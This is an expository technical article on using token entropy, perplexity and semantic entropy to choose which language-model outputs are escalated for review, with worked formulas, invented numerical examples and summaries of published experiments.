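# Token-Level Uncertainty as a Signal for Escalating Model Outputs to Oversight

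## How uncertainty scores decide which outputs are reviewed

Escalation means sending a language model's output to a person, or to a stronger and more expensive checker, instead of releasing it. Systems that answer questions, moderate posts or write code need some form of escalation because the models produce more than people can read. A common design scores each output and escalates those that score above a threshold. One possible score that takes little computation is the model's uncertainty about its next words. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a paper on content moderation shared between models and people, lists entropy, a measure of that uncertainty, among the widely used heuristics for deciding what to escalate.

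*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) documents the shortage of reviewers in software. It followed 802 developers at a company whose management had asked for double the output with AI tools. Pull requests (proposed changes to the code) rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 volume, while the pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the median reviewer's approvals without a comment roughly doubled. Developers did not revert a larger share of changes afterwards, so there is no sign here of a sudden drop in quality. But when reviewers can't check everything, there has to be some way to choose what they check.

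### From token probabilities to a score

A language model writes in tokens, units that are a word or part of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The decoding software picks one token, appends it, and the process repeats. Since each probability is conditional on everything before it, the probabilities along an answer multiply into the probability of the whole answer. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $L$ tokens,

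$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}),$$

where $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before position $i$.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Scotland and the model answers "It is Edinburgh". The probabilities below are invented, and each word counts as one token. A real vocabulary would have many thousands more candidate tokens with tiny probabilities.

| Position | Candidate tokens | Token produced | Its probability | Entropy (bits) |
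|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It 0.5, The 0.25, Edinburgh 0.25 | It | 0.5 | 1.50 |
| 2 | is 1.0 | is | 1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | Edinburgh 0.9, Glasgow 0.1 | Edinburgh | 0.9 | 0.47 |

The answer as a whole has probability 0.5 × 1.0 × 0.9 = 0.45.

The last column holds the next-token entropy, the spread of the distribution at one position:

$$H_i = -\sum_{v \in V} p(v \mid x, y_{<i}) \log_2 p(v \mid x, y_{<i}),$$

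with the sum running over the vocabulary $V$. It is zero when one token is certain, as at position 2, and grows as the probability spreads over more candidates. To get one number for an answer, the system has to aggregate. *Entropy Sentinel* (2026) gives the mean, the maximum and the sum over positions as the options, which here come to 0.66, 1.50 and 1.97 bits.

Sequence log-probability uses only the tokens that the model actually produced:

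$$\log_2 p(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \log_2 p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}).$$

For "It is Edinburgh" this is −1 + 0 − 0.15 = −1.15. Perplexity averages the same quantity over the length of the answer and undoes the logarithm:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y) = 2^{-\frac{1}{L}\log_2 p(y \mid x)}.$$

That gives a perplexity of $2^{0.38}$, or about 1.3, as if the model had been choosing among 1.3 equally likely tokens at each step. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, but the literature uses the term loosely. *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) reports thresholds between 0.084 and 0.141 for a score it calls perplexity, so the score must be the logarithm of perplexity.

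Entropy and log-probability can diverge. If the software in the example had drawn "Glasgow" at position 3, the sequence log-probability would have dropped to −4.32 and the perplexity would have risen to 2.7. The entropies would have stayed the same, because the three distributions don't depend on which token is drawn from the last one. A threshold on mean entropy would therefore flag both the right answer and the wrong one, or neither.

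Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, point out another problem with adding up entropies along one answer. They describe generation as a tree with a branch for every possible token, and a sum along one path ignores the other branches. The table, for example, doesn't include what would have followed "The". Computing the entropy of the whole output requires the whole tree, which is far too large to enumerate, so methods that use this quantity estimate it from several sampled answers.

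Token-level scores, meaning any uncertainty scores computed from token probabilities, are attractive mainly because they require so little extra computation. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) describes token log-probabilities as a by-product of decoding that requires no additional computation. Using these scores for escalation extends Chow's rule (1970) from classification, which defers a case when the predicted class has low probability. Unlike a class label, however, an answer is a sequence of predictions whose length varies. *Language Model Cascades* (Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) found with the FLAN-T5 models of the time that using summed log-probability tends to escalate long outputs regardless of quality, while using the average over-corrects and tends to escalate short ones.

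### Two kinds of uncertainty

A high uncertainty score can have different causes. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model does not know, and more knowledge could remove it. If a model is asked what year a minor treaty was signed and spreads its probability over four years, that spread is epistemic, because the question has exactly one right answer. Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even with full knowledge. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a request to name an animal that lives in the desert. A model that knows every desert animal still has to divide its probability among answers such as camels, jackals and scorpions.

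The difference matters for escalation because a reviewer can correct the treaty's date but has no need to check whether "camel" should have been "jackal". Yet both cases can produce the same entropy, and part of an output's total entropy may reflect only a choice between wordings. In the Scotland example, 1.5 of the 1.97 bits arise at the first word, where all the candidates can lead to Edinburgh.

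The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that someone who knew the full physical state of a coin could predict a toss, the stock example of aleatoric uncertainty, better than chance. What counts as irreducible therefore depends on the analyst's model of the situation. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) questions the definition of epistemic uncertainty, arguing that some ignorance survives any amount of data from the setting where the system runs, even though a single observation from elsewhere would end it. Goloburda and colleagues hesitate to call the desert animals example aleatoric, since several true answers are not noise. The terms are still useful here for roughly separating spread that signals possible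 error from spread that does not.

### Thresholds and error rates

Selective prediction is the standard framework for turning a score into a decision. The system accepts an output if its uncertainty score $u$ is at most a threshold $\tau$, and withholds or escalates it otherwise. Coverage is the share of outputs accepted, and selective risk is the error rate among them. Lowering $\tau$ normally reduces both, provided that errors tend to have higher scores than correct outputs.

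One way to set $\tau$ is to decide first how many outputs to escalate. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii et al., 2026) does this with an agent that uses a small model for text-based household and maze tasks and passes uncertain decisions to a large one. It sets a target number of large-model calls per episode and uses the threshold that came closest to it in calibration runs. On the household tasks, one small model succeeded in 68% of episodes alone and in 81% when perplexity decided which steps went to GPT-5.2. Random deferral reached 77%, so most of the gain came from using the better model at all, and a smaller part came from using perplexity to choose the steps.

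The other way to set the threshold is to start from a tolerable error rate. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, take a set of answers already known to be right or wrong and pick the largest threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted answers within the target. This works only if such a threshold exists. For one 8-billion-parameter model on biomedical questions, no threshold on the entropy-based scores brought the error rate down to 15% while leaving a useful share of answers accepted.

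A threshold's true-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of right outputs it flags. Both rise as the threshold falls. Plotting the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it is the AUROC. This equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4 and three right ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the wrong answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83. Piatrashyn and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.71 for mean token entropy and 0.68 for perplexity on 2,411 of their agent's action choices.

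In that experiment another language model decided which steps were mistakes, and errors in such labels can distort the measured AUROC. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, show that if each correctness label is flipped at random with probability $p$, a true AUROC of $A$ becomes $A(1-2p)+p$. With one label in ten wrong, 0.80 falls to 0.74. Random errors affect every uncertainty score in the same way, at least in large samples, but systematic mislabelling can change which score performs best.

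AUROC also leaves out how common errors are, and a review queue depends heavily on that. Take 10,000 outputs of which 500 are wrong. At the chosen threshold the score flags 40% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones:

| | Wrong (500) | Right (9,500) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 200 | 475 | 675 |
| Released | 300 | 9,025 | 9,325 |

A 5% false-positive rate leads to many unnecessary reviews because correct outputs outnumber errors nineteen to one. Only 200 of the 675 reviews (under 30%) find an error, and 300 errors pass without review. The error rate among released outputs falls from 5% to 3.2%. Reviewing 675 outputs at random would have found about 34 errors, so the score is much better than random selection, but it is far from an adequate safeguard.

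If only 100 of the 10,000 outputs were wrong, the same two rates would yield 40 true alarms and 495 false ones, so reviewers would find an error in about one of every thirteen flagged outputs. As models improve, a larger share of flags will therefore be false alarms, unless the false-positive rate falls along with the error rate. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that look for faulty citations, reports that if 2% of entries were bad, about 24 of every 25 flags from GPT-5.1 would be false alarms.

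Reviewers at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, had the same problem, although their flags came from language models acting as judges rather than from token probabilities. In *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026) report that 24 of 4,002 flags were genuine before they recalibrated the judges, and 43 of 88 afterwards. They argue that in a mature product even a 1% false-positive rate overwhelms the analysts. A much better operating point is possible where failures leave visible traces. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), a simple text classifier that flagged 10% of agent runs found 72% of the runs in which the agent had wrongly reported success, although half of its flags were false alarms.

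### When a review is worth having

In the 10,000-output case, reviewers find one error for every 3.4 outputs they review. Whether this is worth the effort depends on how much harm an undetected error would do and on whether reviewers correct the errors they find. Correction is easy to overlook because nearly all evaluations of uncertainty scores consider only whether the output was wrong.

*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) studied escalation from a small model to a large one. It separated all cases where the small model is wrong from those where the large model is also right, since escalation is worthwhile only in the latter. The small model needs no help on easy questions, and both models fail on the hardest ones, so the useful escalations lie between these extremes. Ranking school mathematics problems by difficulty predicted useful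 escalations with an AUROC of 0.52, which is close to chance. A score that only tracks difficulty will first escalate the problems that the large model is least likely to solve.

Computing the score also costs money. Some methods, such as semantic entropy, which estimates disagreement in meaning, require several sampled answers to every question before any decision to escalate. Pishehvar and colleagues calculate that, with ten samples per question and one question in ten escalated, this approach is cheaper than calling the large model every time only if the large model costs more than eleven times as much per answer as the small one.

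When people do the checking, the same problem becomes one of deciding which outputs to review first. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes ranking outputs by the estimated chance of error, times how readily a reviewer could fix it, times its impact, divided by the cost of the review. The paper compares this with ranking by the chance of error alone on 720 answers, half of them wrong. Both rankings left about 60% of the wrong answers unreviewed, the minimum possible when only 20% of all answers could be reviewed. After repairs, 88% of the wrong answers remained wrong when ranked by the chance of error alone, compared with 72% under the proposed ranking. The size of this gap is only a rough guide, because fixed rules stood in for the reviewers and the benchmark's designers chose how repairable each type of error was. Real reviewers add another difficulty, as the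 silent approvals at the software company suggest. *READY or Not* (2026), which deals with agents in businesses, accordingly counts the human review path as part of the system under test.

A token-level score measures how widely the model spread its probability across possible next tokens, or how improbable the chosen tokens were. It is useful for escalation only if it correlates with something that makes an output worth reviewing.

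## The objection that token entropy counts wordings

The main objection to token-level scores is that they measure how a language model spreads probability over strings, whereas a reviewer cares about what the strings mean. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of a model that splits its probability between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital", even though both give the same answer. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026) shows the same problem within one sentence about a price. If a model has written "$1," and gives high probability to both "699" and "499", it is uncertain about the price. A few tokens later, it may split its probability between "an" and "the", where the choice doesn't matter. Next-token entropy doesn't depend on what the candidates mean, so it can be equally high at both positions.

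### Meaning and wording as parts of one entropy

To state the objection precisely, let $S$ be the string a model produces for a given prompt and $M$ its meaning, and assume that each string has exactly one meaning in context. The context matters because "Paris" asserts nothing by itself, but as a reply to a question it can mean the same as a full sentence. Many strings may share a meaning, and Kuhn and colleagues call such a group an equivalence class.

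The chain rule of information theory expands the joint entropy of two variables in either order:

$$H(S, M) = H(S) + H(M \mid S) = H(M) + H(S \mid M).$$

The term $H(M \mid S)$ is the uncertainty about the meaning that remains for someone who has read the string. By the assumption it is zero, which leaves

$$H(S) = H(M) + H(S \mid M).$$

The entropy over strings is therefore the entropy over meanings plus the entropy of wording given meaning. (If some strings were ambiguous even in context, we would also have to subtract $H(M \mid S)$.) Applying the chain rule again, token by token, shows that $H(S)$ is also the expected sum of the next-token entropies along an answer. Token entropy thus contains both parts, and we can't tell from the total how large each one is.

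Suppose that two models answer the question about the capital of France with these probabilities:

| | Answers | Entropy over strings (bits) | Entropy over meanings | Entropy of wording given meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | "Paris" 0.4, "It's Paris" 0.3, "The capital is Paris" 0.3 | 1.57 | 0 | 1.57 |
| Model B | "Paris" 0.5, "Lyon" 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

No threshold on string entropy will send only Model B's answers to a reviewer, even though half of them are wrong. A threshold below 1 bit escalates both models' answers, one between 1 and 1.57 bits escalates only Model A's, and one above 1.57 bits escalates neither.

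Sequence log-probability has the same fault, since "Paris" scores −1.32 from Model A and −1 from Model B. Averaging entropy over length makes the result depend on which wording the model happens to produce. All of Model A's entropy arises at the first word, so its mean entropy (counting each word as one token and ignoring the end of the answer) is 1.57 bits if it outputs "Paris" and 0.39 if it outputs "The capital is Paris". Model B's 1 bit falls between these two values.

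In practice, token entropy usually includes both uncertainty about meaning and uncertainty about wording. Kuhn and colleagues compare two models. The first answers "Paris", "Rome" or "London" with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the second gives the same probabilities to "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London". Both have 1.36 bits of entropy over strings. When the probabilities of strings with the same meaning are added together, the first model's entropy stays at 1.36 bits and the second's falls to 0.47.

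How well a threshold catches errors depends only on how the score ranks outputs. If every question allowed the same amount of variation in wording, the wording term would add a constant to every score and leave the ranking unchanged. The objection applies when the term differs between outputs for reasons unrelated to error, as it does between Models A and B. We cannot tell from the identity whether these differences are large enough to matter. That is an empirical question, and data on how much people vary their own wording are somewhat relevant to it.

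### Entropy over meanings is not ignorance either

Removing the wording term leaves $H(M)$, which still mixes uncertainty about the correct answer with variety among correct answers. It is 2 bits both for a model guessing evenly among four treaty dates and for one choosing evenly among four desert animals, all of them correct. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) criticizes semantic entropy, the estimate of $H(M)$ that Kuhn and colleagues introduced, for being high when a model gives diverse valid answers. The paper adds a case that is harder to classify. "In the 1920s" implies "in the early 20th century" but not the reverse, so the two answers differ in meaning and raise the entropy, although both can be true.

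Ambiguous questions have a similar effect. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) uses the question "Who won the championship in 2024?", which doesn't specify the championship. A model that knows every winner could still give several names. The paper argues that the spread of answers is a poor guide to ambiguity because it also depends on what the model knows. A model that knows the winner in only one sport may give that name every time, which makes the question look clear, while a model that knows none of the winners may invent a new name each time, which makes the question look more ambiguous than it is. The paper therefore proposes measuring the spread over interpretations of the question instead of over answers.

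A low value of $H(M)$ does not guarantee knowledge. If Model A had output "Lyon" in three different wordings, its row in the table would contain the same numbers.

### Why one model's entropy cannot isolate what it does not know

The textbook way to isolate epistemic uncertainty is to treat the model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine its predictions, as uncertain too. Training could have produced other parameters that fit the data about as well, and $p(\theta)$ stands for a distribution over these possibilities. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, give the standard formula for an output $y$ and a prompt $x$:

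$$H[y \mid x] = \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)}\big[H[y \mid x, \theta]\big] + I[y; \theta \mid x].$$

The left side is the entropy of the prediction obtained by averaging over all possible models. The first term on the right is the average entropy of a single model, which counts as aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the mutual information between the output and the parameters, which counts as epistemic uncertainty. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes it as how much knowing the parameters reduces uncertainty about the output. This term is large when plausible models make confident predictions that conflict.

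If a distribution gives two models equal weight, and one puts all its probability on Paris while the other puts all of its on Lyon, the averaged prediction has 1 bit of entropy. Each model's own prediction has none, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If both models instead split their probability evenly between Paris and Lyon, the averaged prediction still has 1 bit of entropy, but so does each model's own prediction, and the mutual information is zero.

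A single model gives $H[y \mid x, \theta]$ for only one value of $\theta$. Putting all the weight of $p(\theta)$ on that value makes the mutual information zero by definition, so the formula classes all of the model's entropy as aleatoric. This includes the entropy from Model B's guess between Paris and Lyon, which is plainly due to ignorance. One model's entropy contains an unknown amount of epistemic uncertainty, which the formula can't isolate without a second model for comparison.

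In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) reach a similar result by a different argument. They consider a calibrated model, meaning that tokens it gives 70% probability appear 70% of the time. Its average next-token entropy equals the entropy the text would have for a perfect predictor plus the information in the context that the model fails to use. Calibration doesn't guarantee that the second term is small, because a model that ignores the context and always predicts each token's overall frequency is perfectly calibrated.

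They also measured how well entropy tracks the gap between a model's predictions and the truth. They used a stronger model's predictions as a stand-in for the truth and computed the gap for weaker models at each position in a sample of recent web text. In the largest models tested from four public families, one model's entropy accounted for 10% to 27% of the variance in this gap, while disagreement among two or three models accounted for 27% to 54%. For small models that predict one character at a time, entropy was the better predictor at every size. These figures concern single tokens of running text rather than whole answers, so they are little guide to error rates in a review queue, but they suggest that one model's entropy is a weak measure of how far its predictions are from the truth.

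Disagreement between models also fails to reveal a gap in knowledge that they all share. The formula puts such a gap in the first term, as in the example where both models are split evenly. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues therefore deny that mutual information across an ensemble measures the full epistemic uncertainty. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues had already questioned both terms, and whether the two kinds of uncertainty should add up at all, in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022). *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists, among other defects, that mutual information does not reach its maximum under complete ignorance. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) points to studies in which the two terms correlate strongly in practice.

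The formula also doesn't account for differences in wording. If one model always answers "Paris" and another always answers "It's Paris", the mutual information over strings is 1 bit, even though the models agree completely. One would have to group the answers by meaning before comparing the models.

The compute required is the more immediate obstacle. Kuhn and colleagues leave out mutual information because they want a method that works on existing models without modification, and *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) states that mutual information has no tractable estimator at the scale of language models. *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles* (2024) reduces the compute by training several small add-on modules for one pretrained model and treating the resulting models as an ensemble. But models that share part of their training disagree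 less. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate that copies of a model that separate halfway through training disagree about 63% less than independently trained models, and add-on modules attached late in training reduced disagreement further.

Another workaround replaces the ensemble with a larger model. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) takes tokens where a small model has high entropy and checks the large model's entropy at the same point. If the large model has low entropy, the small model's uncertainty is labeled "epistemic-like"; otherwise, it is labeled "aleatoric-like". The labels are noisy because the large model's knowledge also has gaps.

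### Surface form competition

The problem of competing wordings came up earlier in the scoring of multiple-choice tests. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) examined it in OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3. The simplest way to test such a model was to compute the probability of each listed option as a continuation of the question and pick the most probable one. But the probabilities of all possible strings add up to 1, so any probability the model assigns to "PC" is unavailable to "computer", even where the two mean the same thing.

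One of their questions is what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The correct option is "whirlpool bath", but a model may well put more probability on "bathtub", which isn't listed, and a wrong option such as "puddle" can then get more probability than the correct one. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". When "U.S. of A." replaced "USA", it gave "Canada" the higher probability.

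Their correction scores an option by how much the question raises its probability:

$$\mathrm{PMI_{DC}}(x, y) = \log \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})}.$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ the option, and $x_{\text{domain}}$ a short stub such as "the answer is:". The name stands for domain conditional pointwise mutual information. Unlike the mutual information with the parameters, this measure compares one question with one answer and needs only one model. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has probability 0.01 after the question and 0.0001 after the stub, while "puddle" has 0.02 and 0.001. Ranking by probability alone would put "puddle" first, but the question makes "whirlpool bath" 100 times as likely and "puddle" only 20 times. The division largely cancels the rarity of an unusual phrase, because the phrase is improbable after both the question and the stub.

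The correction gave the best or equal best accuracy on between 63% and 87% of the test sets, depending on the model. With the largest GPT-3, it raised accuracy over plain probability from 33% to 58% on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and from 61% to 67% on CommonsenseQA. But it lowered accuracy from 74% to 63% on ARC Easy, a set of easier science questions. Holtzman and colleagues suspect that the right answers there are often stock phrases, so an option's prior probability is useful evidence that dividing by it removes.

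To show that competition was the cause, they reversed the items in a cause-and-effect test. The original items compared reasons such as "it was 3 AM" and "it was crowded" as endings to "the bar closed because". In the reversed version, they put each reason first and computed the probability that "the bar closed" came next. Every option then leads to the same string, so the options cannot compete. In one example, the log-probability of "it was 3 AM" was about −16 and that of the equally good "it was 3:30AM" was about −20. After the reversal, the log-probability of "the bar closed" was about −12 for both reasons.

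The effect on individual strings is real, but the accuracy figures support the causal claim less well than the paper suggests. If competition had lowered the accuracy of plain probability, that accuracy should have risen after the reversal. It rose for four of the eight models, fell for three, and stayed the same for one. For the largest model, it fell from 85.2% to 83.6%, whereas the correction had reached 89.2% on the original items. Awkward phrasing in the reversed sentences may account for some of the shortfall.

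### The 2023 test

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, objected that earlier work had inferred the competition from gains in accuracy, which can have other causes. Measuring it directly would require a list of every synonym of every option. They found a bound that needs no such list. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of listed options, the probability that competing wordings have taken from them can't be larger than the probability that falls outside the set:

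$$\text{competition} \le 1 - \sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}} P(\ell \mid x).$$

Competition between wordings cannot change which option wins if the probability outside the answer options is smaller than the gap between the top two. If "whirlpool bath" has probability 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, the remaining 0.10 could raise "puddle" only to 0.45, even if it consisted entirely of synonyms for "puddle". If the two probabilities were 0.40 and 0.30, the remaining 0.30 could raise "puddle" to 0.60 and reverse the result.

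They then tried to remove the competition by showing the model the options in the prompt, along with a few solved examples. This worked on six models from 2023 or earlier. With two solved examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of the predictions of the models trained to follow instructions. But putting more probability on the listed options did not always go with higher accuracy. On MMLU, a broad test of exam questions, the rank correlation between the two was 0.98 for text-davinci-003 and 1.00 for FLAN-T5, but −0.84 for both GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, neither of which had instruction training. Those two models were most accurate when the prompt contained only the question, which was also when they put the least probability on the options.

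Showing the model the options without the question raised the average probability it assigned to them from 0% to 67%. Adding the question raised that probability by only 3 more percentage points, but raised accuracy by 12. A model can therefore learn from the prompt which wordings to use without getting better at choosing among them.

Holtzman and colleagues' correction always improved accuracy when the prompt left out the options, but it generally reduced accuracy for the strongest models, which do better when the prompt includes the options. Wiegreffe and colleagues also point out that the correction penalises an option for being the answer to many other questions. It has a further drawback for escalation because its ratios can exceed 1 and do not form a probability distribution, so one cannot compute an entropy directly from them.

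The 2023 result weakens the objection for tasks with a fixed set of answers. If the model must reply with a single letter, nearly all its probability goes to the listed letters, so the wording term almost vanishes and token entropy is close to entropy over the options. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) still handles competing wordings this way, through careful prompt design. Even then, the condition guarantees only which answer wins. In the example with 0.55 and 0.35, "whirlpool bath" wins in any case, but if the remaining 0.10 belongs to "bathtub", the probability of the meaning is 0.65. A system that escalates answers below 0.60 would escalate this one if it ignored the synonym, but not if it counted it.

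The objection still applies to free text, where there is no list of options to put in the prompt. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, also says that token-level probability conflates variation in language with uncertainty about meaning. The obvious remedy is to pool the probabilities of wordings that share a meaning. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) accepts this for simple cases, such as a model that divides its probability between "heads" and "the coin landed on heads", but warns that it is not straightforward to generalise.

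## The case for measuring disagreement in meaning

Kuhn and colleagues accept the objection to token entropy but keep entropy itself. A model, they argue, can word one answer in many ways and still be reliable, but not if its answers to the same question contradict each other. They therefore pool the probability of all wordings that share a meaning and measure the spread that is left, which amounts to estimating $H(M)$ and leaving out $H(S \mid M)$. For an equivalence class $c$,

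$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x), \qquad \mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\log_2 p(c \mid x),$$

where SE stands for semantic entropy.

Disagreement in meaning should track errors because a model that knows a fact ought to give the same answer every time, while a model that doesn't know has to guess, and its guesses vary. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking for the capital of France three times, where one model answers "Paris" each time and another answers "Naples", "Rome" and "Berlin". This reasoning assumes that the question has one right answer. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), the follow-up paper in *Nature*, does not try to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, so questions with several right answers, like the one about desert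 animals, remain a problem for its method too. But the method needs no examples of right and wrong answers.

### From ten answers to one number

To estimate this entropy, the method samples several answers to the same prompt, usually ten, changing only the random seed, which fixes the random choices made in decoding. How much the answers vary depends on the temperature, a setting that makes improbable tokens more likely as it increases. The samples mostly repeat each other at a low temperature and turn into nonsense at a very high one. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at 0.5, and Farquhar and colleagues used 1.

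The next step is to sort the answers into classes by meaning, using entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers go into the same class only if each entails the other, so "in the 1920s" and "in the early 20th century" go into different classes. To test for entailment, the 2023 paper uses DeBERTa, a small language model trained to label pairs of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Most of the 2024 experiments use GPT-3.5 instead.

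The software puts the question in front of each answer before testing, so that even a one-word answer makes a full statement. It still makes mistakes. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a blog post by the Oxford research group behind both papers, gives an example in which the system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about which organ encephalitis inflames.

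Testing every pair among ten answers would take 45 comparisons, each in two directions. The algorithm needs fewer because if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. The first answer starts a class. The algorithm compares each later answer with one member of each existing class, adds it to the class that matches, and starts a new class if none does. With three meanings among the ten answers, this takes at most 24 comparisons.

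What remains is to give each class a probability. The probability-weighted version adds up the sequence probabilities of the sampled strings in each class $C_i$ and rescales the sums so that they add up to 1:

$$\hat p(C_i \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{s \in C_i} p(s \mid x)}{\sum_{j}\sum_{s \in C_j} p(s \mid x)}.$$

The count-based version, which Farquhar and colleagues call discrete semantic entropy, uses the share of the $M$ sampled answers that fall into the class. If $n_i$ of them do, then

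$$\hat p(C_i \mid x) = \frac{n_i}{M}.$$

In both cases the score is $-\sum_i \hat p(C_i \mid x)\log_2 \hat p(C_i \mid x)$. The count-based version needs only the text of the answers, so it also works with models whose providers don't release token probabilities.

Suppose a model answers the question "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times, with these invented probabilities:

| Answer | Times drawn | Sequence probability | Class |
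|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 3 | 0.30 | Canberra |
| "It's Canberra" | 2 | 0.15 | Canberra |
| "The capital is Canberra" | 1 | 0.10 | Canberra |
| "Sydney" | 2 | 0.15 | Sydney |
| "It's Sydney" | 1 | 0.05 | Sydney |
| "Melbourne" | 1 | 0.05 | Melbourne |

Counting gives the classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the semantic entropy is 0.44 + 0.52 + 0.33 = 1.30 bits. The same calculation on the six ungrouped strings gives 2.45 bits. The difference of 1.15 bits is, by the chain rule, the entropy of wording given meaning.

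The weighted version counts each distinct wording once and adds the probabilities of wordings with the same meaning. The sums are 0.55 for Canberra, 0.20 for Sydney and 0.05 for Melbourne. They total 0.80 because the other 0.20 belongs to strings that the sample missed. Dividing each sum by 0.80 gives 0.69, 0.25 and 0.06, for a semantic entropy of 1.12 bits. The two versions differ slightly because the frequencies in ten draws only approximate the model's probabilities.

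Farquhar and colleagues also normalise for length. They take the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities instead of their product, so that a long answer doesn't get a tiny weight merely for being long. They admit that this has little theoretical justification. It also means the weights are no longer the model's actual probabilities for the answers, so the weighted score is only loosely an estimate of $H(M)$.

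The 2023 paper used a different formula for the last step:

$$\mathrm{SE}(x) \approx -\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i=1}^{|C|} \log_2 p(C_i \mid x).$$

This formula averages over the classes found, so a meaning that came up once counts as much as one that came up six times. With the unscaled sums from the example, it gives 2.50 bits, but the most that three meanings can have is 1.58. OATML reports that switching to the weighted formula gave much better results, and that the old and new estimators should have the same expected value. That would be plausible if the old formula averaged over sampled answers, but as printed it averages over distinct meanings.

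Both later versions are still in use. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false model output, implements the weighted version, and *HalluScan* (2026), a similar benchmark, implements the count-based version. *HalluScan* also divides the score by its maximum, the logarithm of the number of samples, so scores range from 0 to 1. On this scale, the Australian example would score 0.39.

### The 2023 experiments

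Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on OPT, a family of open models, in sizes up to 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 questions from each of two datasets. In TriviaQA the model has to answer from memory, and in CoQA it answers questions about a passage that it has in front of it. An answer counted as correct if it shared a long enough sequence of words with the reference answer. For the largest model, the AUROCs were:

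| | TriviaQA | CoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.828 | 0.767 |
| Length-normalised entropy over strings | 0.802 | 0.753 |
| Number of distinct meanings | 0.79 | 0.66 |

The entropy over strings also used repeated samples, so the difference between the first two rows shows what grouping by meaning adds. The difference is small, at 0.026 on TriviaQA and 0.014 on CoQA. When Kuhn and colleagues required an exact match with the reference answer, the CoQA scores fell to 0.675 and 0.673, which are almost equal. However, the advantage of grouping by meaning grew with the number of samples. OATML later reported that bugs in how the code handled tokens had made the 2023 results much worse than they should have been.

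Ten answers to the same question had more distinct meanings, on average, when the model got the question wrong. On TriviaQA, the average was 3.89 for questions it got wrong and 1.89 for those it got right. On CoQA, where the model was right 82% of the time and could read the answer in the passage, the averages were 1.77 and 1.27. Counting meanings worked nearly as well as semantic entropy on TriviaQA but clearly worse on CoQA. The count does not distinguish a nine-to-one split from an even one, and when most questions produce only one or two meanings, it provides few values for ranking them.

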